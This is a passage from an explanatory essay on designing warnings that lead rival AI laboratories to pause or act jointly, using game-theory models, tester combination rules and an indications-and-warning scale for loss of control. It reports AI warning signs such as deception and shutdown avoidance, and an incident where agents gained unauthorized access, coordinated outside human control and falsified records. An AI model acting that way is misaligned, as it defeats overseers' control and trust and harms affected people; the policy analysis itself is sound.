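To see how the last announcement works, suppose each laboratory planned to act only on a signal above 4.5. Without the alarm, a laboratory with a signal of exactly 4.5 would think there was a 50% chance that the other's signal was lower. The alarm rules out stakes below 3.1, which reduces that chance to 46% and raises the laboratory's estimate of the stakes to 4.66. Acting is now worth 4.66 − 4.60, or about 0.07, so the laboratory would also act at slightly lower signals, and 4.5 can't be the cutoff. The same reasoning rules out every other cutoff, so both laboratories act whatever their signals.

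The exact figure fails because both laboratories can infer from it that neither would act alone. After the coarse alarm, each can still suppose that the other has seen evidence strong enough to make it act alone. Inostroza and Pavan (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*. They assume that players will settle on the outcome the designer likes least. Under that assumption, the best announcement leads everyone to make the same choice but leaves them unsure why the others are making it. They conclude that regulators' tests of banks should make investors' response predictable without producing agreement about how sound the banks are.

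A pass/fail warning is best in their model if no announcement can change which player is more optimistic. Otherwise, extra detail can help. In one example, no pass/fail test can prevent every avoidable bank failure, but a test can do so if it also reports whether a passing bank's strength is middling or extreme. That detail makes the previously more pessimistic investors the more confident ones, and their willingness to invest leads the rest to invest too. For AI, naming the type of danger might have a similar effect if Alder's tests were better at detecting cyberattacks and Birch's at detecting deception.

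Inostroza and Pavan also show that other rules can do better than a single threshold, even in Goldstein and Huang's setting. A regulator can prevent more bank collapses by passing some scattered groups of weaker banks and failing some stronger ones, because investors then find it harder to work out together how weak a passing bank is. An AI institute could hardly defend warning at stakes of 3 but not at 4. It would also have less reason to use such a rule, since a single threshold is best if the importance of success rises steeply enough with the stakes and private signals are noisy enough.

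A simple alarm has two weaknesses. First, it helps less when rivals already have good evidence. If the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the institute can guarantee joint action only by announcing that the stakes are above about 4.7, which is close to the cutoff of 5 that applies without an announcement. Second, the alarm works only if the institute keeps to its rule. Both laboratories gain from joint action at any stakes above 0, so a well-meaning institute might sound the alarm when the stakes are only 1. If the laboratories expect that, they can infer from an alarm only that the stakes are above 0, and it no longer guarantees joint action.

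Engineers still need the details to fix the problem, and sceptics need them to check the institute's work. One compromise is to publish the verdict first and give the evidence to evaluators whom every rival accepts.

### When to announce it

*Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) shows that a promise to make an announcement soon can prevent a panic that an immediate announcement cannot. Its model is about investors, but it also fits two laboratories deciding whether to release a powerful system they could not take back.

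Each of two laboratories can release immediately, which is worth 1 to it, or hold back, which is worth 2 if restraint succeeds and 0 if it fails. There is a small chance that restraint will fail whatever the laboratories do, and a 10% chance that it will pay off for a laboratory even if the other releases. Otherwise, it succeeds only if both hold back. Even if an inspector announces at the start that restraint can succeed, both may still release immediately because each expects the other to.

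Suppose the inspector instead promises to report shortly afterwards if restraint has become hopeless, for example because one laboratory has released its system. A laboratory that waits for this report and then releases late gets 0.95 instead of 1. Even if Alder is sure that Birch will release at once, waiting is worth at least 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.055, so Alder waits. Birch does the same. Unless restraint was hopeless from the start, the inspector sends no report and both laboratories hold back. With these probabilities, the scheme works as long as the delay reduces the payoff by less than about 0.11.

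The inspector must be able to detect a secret release and must report quickly. Basak and Zhou cite the American bank stress test of 2009, which regulators announced in February and completed in May. Studies found it effective, and one author argued that European tests had less effect because they came too late.

However, the scheme persuades players not to take an irreversible step. Basak and Zhou say that the same kind of alert cannot persuade players to take one. It could therefore help delay publication of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, but could not get rivals to delete their models. The alert also works less well if a release can be undone. A laboratory might then release at once and plan to withdraw the system if no alert came, but the release could itself set off the alert. Where possible, a designer should ask rivals to suspend a system first and decide about deleting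 it later.

Rivals who wait for better evidence may act too late. Suppose joint action is worth 16 if a system is dangerous and −4 if it is harmless, and each is equally likely. Acting now is worth 6 on average. If a test in three months would settle the question, waiting and then acting only if the system is dangerous would be worth 8, provided joint action was still possible. Waiting is therefore better unless there is more than a 25% chance that it would be too late to act, so it is a reasonable gamble only if the danger develops slowly. Each laboratory may also wait for the other to move first, long after new tests have stopped adding much information. A fixed date for the decision would limit this delay.

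A long slowdown also needs continuing support. Basak and Zhou (2020), in *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, consider creditors whose loans to a borrower come due on different dates. After each date, the creditors learn whether the borrower has survived. If each group is small enough, no one panics. The last group knows that nobody can withdraw after it, the group before can rely on the last one, and so on back to the start. Members of an AI slowdown could likewise renew their commitments on different dates, with a public check each time. But if only six companies matter, one withdrawal might be enough to end the slowdown.

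An institute could also keep some evidence in reserve. In *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024), a designer stays silent while players choose the action she wants and releases inconclusive public information if they start to abandon it. In the model, she never has a reason to depart from this plan. In practice, rivals who learned that an institute timed its evidence this way might trust it less.

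### Who should announce it

A single testing body gives rivals one verdict to coordinate on, but one mistake or one captured official can mislead them all. Several testers together can be much more accurate than one, depending on the rule for combining their results. Suppose each tester flags 80% of dangerous AI systems and 10% of safe ones, and the testers' errors are independent.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Dangerous systems flagged | Safe systems flagged |
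|---|---|---|
| One tester | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three testers | 99% | 27% |
| At least two of three testers | 90% | 3% |

The two-of-three rule is better than a single tester in both respects, but the advantage disappears if all three testers use the same test. It also shrinks if they publish separately, because each rival can cite the result it prefers. The testers should therefore agree on a rule for combining their results and publish one verdict.

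Rivals may trust their own tests most, but private testing leaves each laboratory unsure what the other has found. The laboratories could instead submit their results to a common body, which would announce only whether the combined evidence had passed the threshold. Like the confidential reports discussed earlier, this would reveal less about who was ahead than publishing the results would.

Briefing rivals separately is riskier than briefing them together in public. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) models a designer who wants to stop people from acting together against a regime. The designer's best method is to tell some people the regime's true strength and others a slightly higher figure. Such small differences can destroy coordination even when no public message could. An institute that wants joint action should therefore give every rival the same figure in public.

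### Refunds and conditional pledges

A warning is easier to act on if rivals have already agreed how to respond. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* argues for emergency protocols and says the risk of losing control remains unaddressed. An agreement can also change what each rival stands to gain or lose by acting, which may help them coordinate more than better evidence would.

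Suppose a fund pays 6 to any laboratory that acts while the other continues. Acting alone is then worth θ − 4 instead of θ − 10, so k falls from 10 to 4 and the cutoff, k/2, falls from 5 to 2. If the stakes are 4 and the private errors have a standard deviation of 1, the probability that each laboratory acts rises from 16% to 98%. Exactly one acts in about 4% of cases, so the fund rarely pays. It would pay most often when the stakes are near 2, because exactly one laboratory would then act about half the time.

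The laboratories could avoid needing outside money if each deposited a bond that would go to the other if it continued while the other acted. A bond of 5 lowers both k and t by 5, so the cutoff, (k + t)/2, falls from 5 to 0. However, someone would have to judge who had really stopped, and money may not make up for a lost lead. Limits on the other laboratory's progress, or access to its computing power, might be better compensation.

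It is less clear which rival to help first. According to Basak and Zhou, Sakovics and Steiner (2012) found in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* that subsidies do more when they go to the more reluctant players. In the earlier example with unequal costs, helping the less reluctant laboratory did more, as long as the more reluctant one took the other's willingness into account.

With a conditional pledge, a laboratory promises to act only if the other makes the same promise. If only one signs, neither has to act, so a signatory cannot end up acting alone and a laboratory that refuses cannot gain from the other's restraint. If courts or inspectors can enforce the pledge, signing is at least as good as refusing at any stakes above 0, even where there would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. If the legal work and bad publicity of signing reduce Alder's payoff by 0.5, then at stakes of 4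 it needs only 12.5% confidence that Birch will sign, compared with the 60% it needs before acting without a pledge.

The strength of such a pledge depends on how well it is enforced. If it needs all six leading companies, each of them has a veto. Requiring only four would remove the veto, but each company might then hope to be one of the two that stay out.

Rivals can also tie a pledge to a trigger, an event that they agree in advance will require action. They may find this easier than negotiating in a crisis, because they do not yet know who will be ahead when the event occurs. But the real danger may not match any event they listed. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, and describes testing them on real incidents. Requiring an incident to meet many criteria could exclude serious ones. If a serious incident had to meet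 all eight, and assessors recognised each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 43% of serious incidents would qualify.

### Warning levels for loss of control

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning for this kind of problem. American analysts developed it during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. They decided in advance which developments would suggest an attack, then watched for them. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology applied the method to loss of control of AI. In its terms, an indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence of that behaviour. The indicators are the seven warning signs mentioned at the start, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown.

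The table summarizes the institute's warning levels. The last column gives examples of what rivals might agree to do at each level and is not part of the institute's scheme.

| Level | Evidence | Possible agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indications | None |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Share test methods |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator | Admit outside evaluators |
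| 3 | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two indicators in the same system | Suspend new releases for a fixed period |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three indicators in one case, concealment or measurable harm | Pause development jointly |
| 5 | Control fails, correction does not work and harm is widespread | Shut systems down |

One of the scheme's creators says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* that the levels should help policymakers identify when to pause, take stock and intervene. Unlike a single alarm, levels let rivals begin with modest measures that need little trust. The levels are also coarse, as they should be according to the theory. But the institute warns that a system may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. Rivals should therefore attach their main joint measures to Level 3 or 4, since Level 5 may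 come too late for any of them.

The scheme also needs someone with the authority to declare a level. The institute took no formal position on which level applied in February, although it reported that all seven indicators had appeared across experiments, academic research and real use. If rivals chose the level themselves, they could disagree widely. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company that wanted to continue could have argued for Level 1 because the incident began in a controlled test. One that wanted to stop could have argued for Level 4 because the agents gained access without permission, coordinated outside human control, falsified records and harmed a real company.

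Other definitions would add to the confusion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that existing definitions of loss of control vary greatly in scope. It proposes three degrees, based on how severe and lasting the harm is. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, so it would probably count as the mildest degree, called deviation.

Such differences can make an agreement fail even if both sides intend to keep it. Suppose Alder is certain that an incident meets the trigger but thinks there is only a 55% chance that Birch agrees. At stakes of 4, Alder needs 60% confidence, so it continues. Rivals could reduce this doubt by separately classifying the same ten past incidents before they sign, and by naming a panel that must rule on any new incident within days. The US–China incident channel would need something similar, because one side can send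 an alert through it without the two sides agreeing on what the alert means.

### False alarms and misleading silence

A false alarm makes the next warning less believable. Suppose rivals think a new warning system has an 80% chance of being good, meaning it flags 90% of dangerous AI systems and 5% of safe ones. Otherwise, it flags half of each, which makes it useless. Before any alarm, they think each AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous.

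The first alarm raises their probability of danger to 59%. If the AI system then proves harmless, their confidence that the warning system is good falls from 80% to 29%, because a good one would rarely give a false alarm. The next alarm, about another AI system, raises their probability of danger to only 29%. If that alarm is also false, a third raises it to only 21%.

If joint action is worth 16 against a dangerous system and −4 against a harmless one, the stakes are 7.9 with the first alarm and 1.9 with the second. Only the first figure is above the even-odds cutoff of 5. The second is also slightly below the cutoff of 2 that applies with a refund.

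A successful response can look like a false alarm, because the disaster never happens. An independent review of the suspended system can correct this impression. If the review confirmed the first alarm, the next alarm would raise the probability of danger to 67% instead of 29%. Rivals should arrange and pay for the review before they need it.

Fear of false alarms can lead designers to set the threshold too high, and laboratories that fear losing the race have reason to bargain for a trigger that no event will reach. A threshold that is too high can be worse than no warning system. Suppose the institute in the first example sounds its alarm only when the stakes are above 9, and the true stakes are 7. With no alarm system, each laboratory would act on its private evidence with a probability of 98%. With the alarm system, both laboratories learn from the institute's silence that the stakes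 are no higher than 9. A laboratory would act alone only if the stakes were above 10, so it is an equilibrium for both to continue, however alarming their own tests are. In this example, the threshold should be above about 3, so that an alarm guarantees joint action, and no higher than 5, so that silence does not discourage laboratories that would otherwise have acted.

### A checklist for a proposed warning system

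- **Audience:** Will every rival whose participation matters receive the same message, and know that the others have received it?
- **Threshold:** Is it high enough for an alarm to persuade rivals to act, and low enough that silence will not falsely reassure them?
- **Timing:** Will the warning come while joint action can still work, and is there a date by which rivals must decide?
- **Testers:** Do they use different methods, and is there a rule for combining their results into one verdict?
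- **Meaning:** Have the rivals classified past incidents in the same way, and who decides if they disagree about a new one?
- **Response:** Does each level of warning lead to a specific measure, starting with steps that rivals can reverse?
- **Payoffs:** What would a rival lose by acting alone or gain by continuing, and does a refund, bond or conditional pledge reduce either amount?
- **Credibility:** Who will find out afterwards whether the alarm was right, and will they publish the answer?
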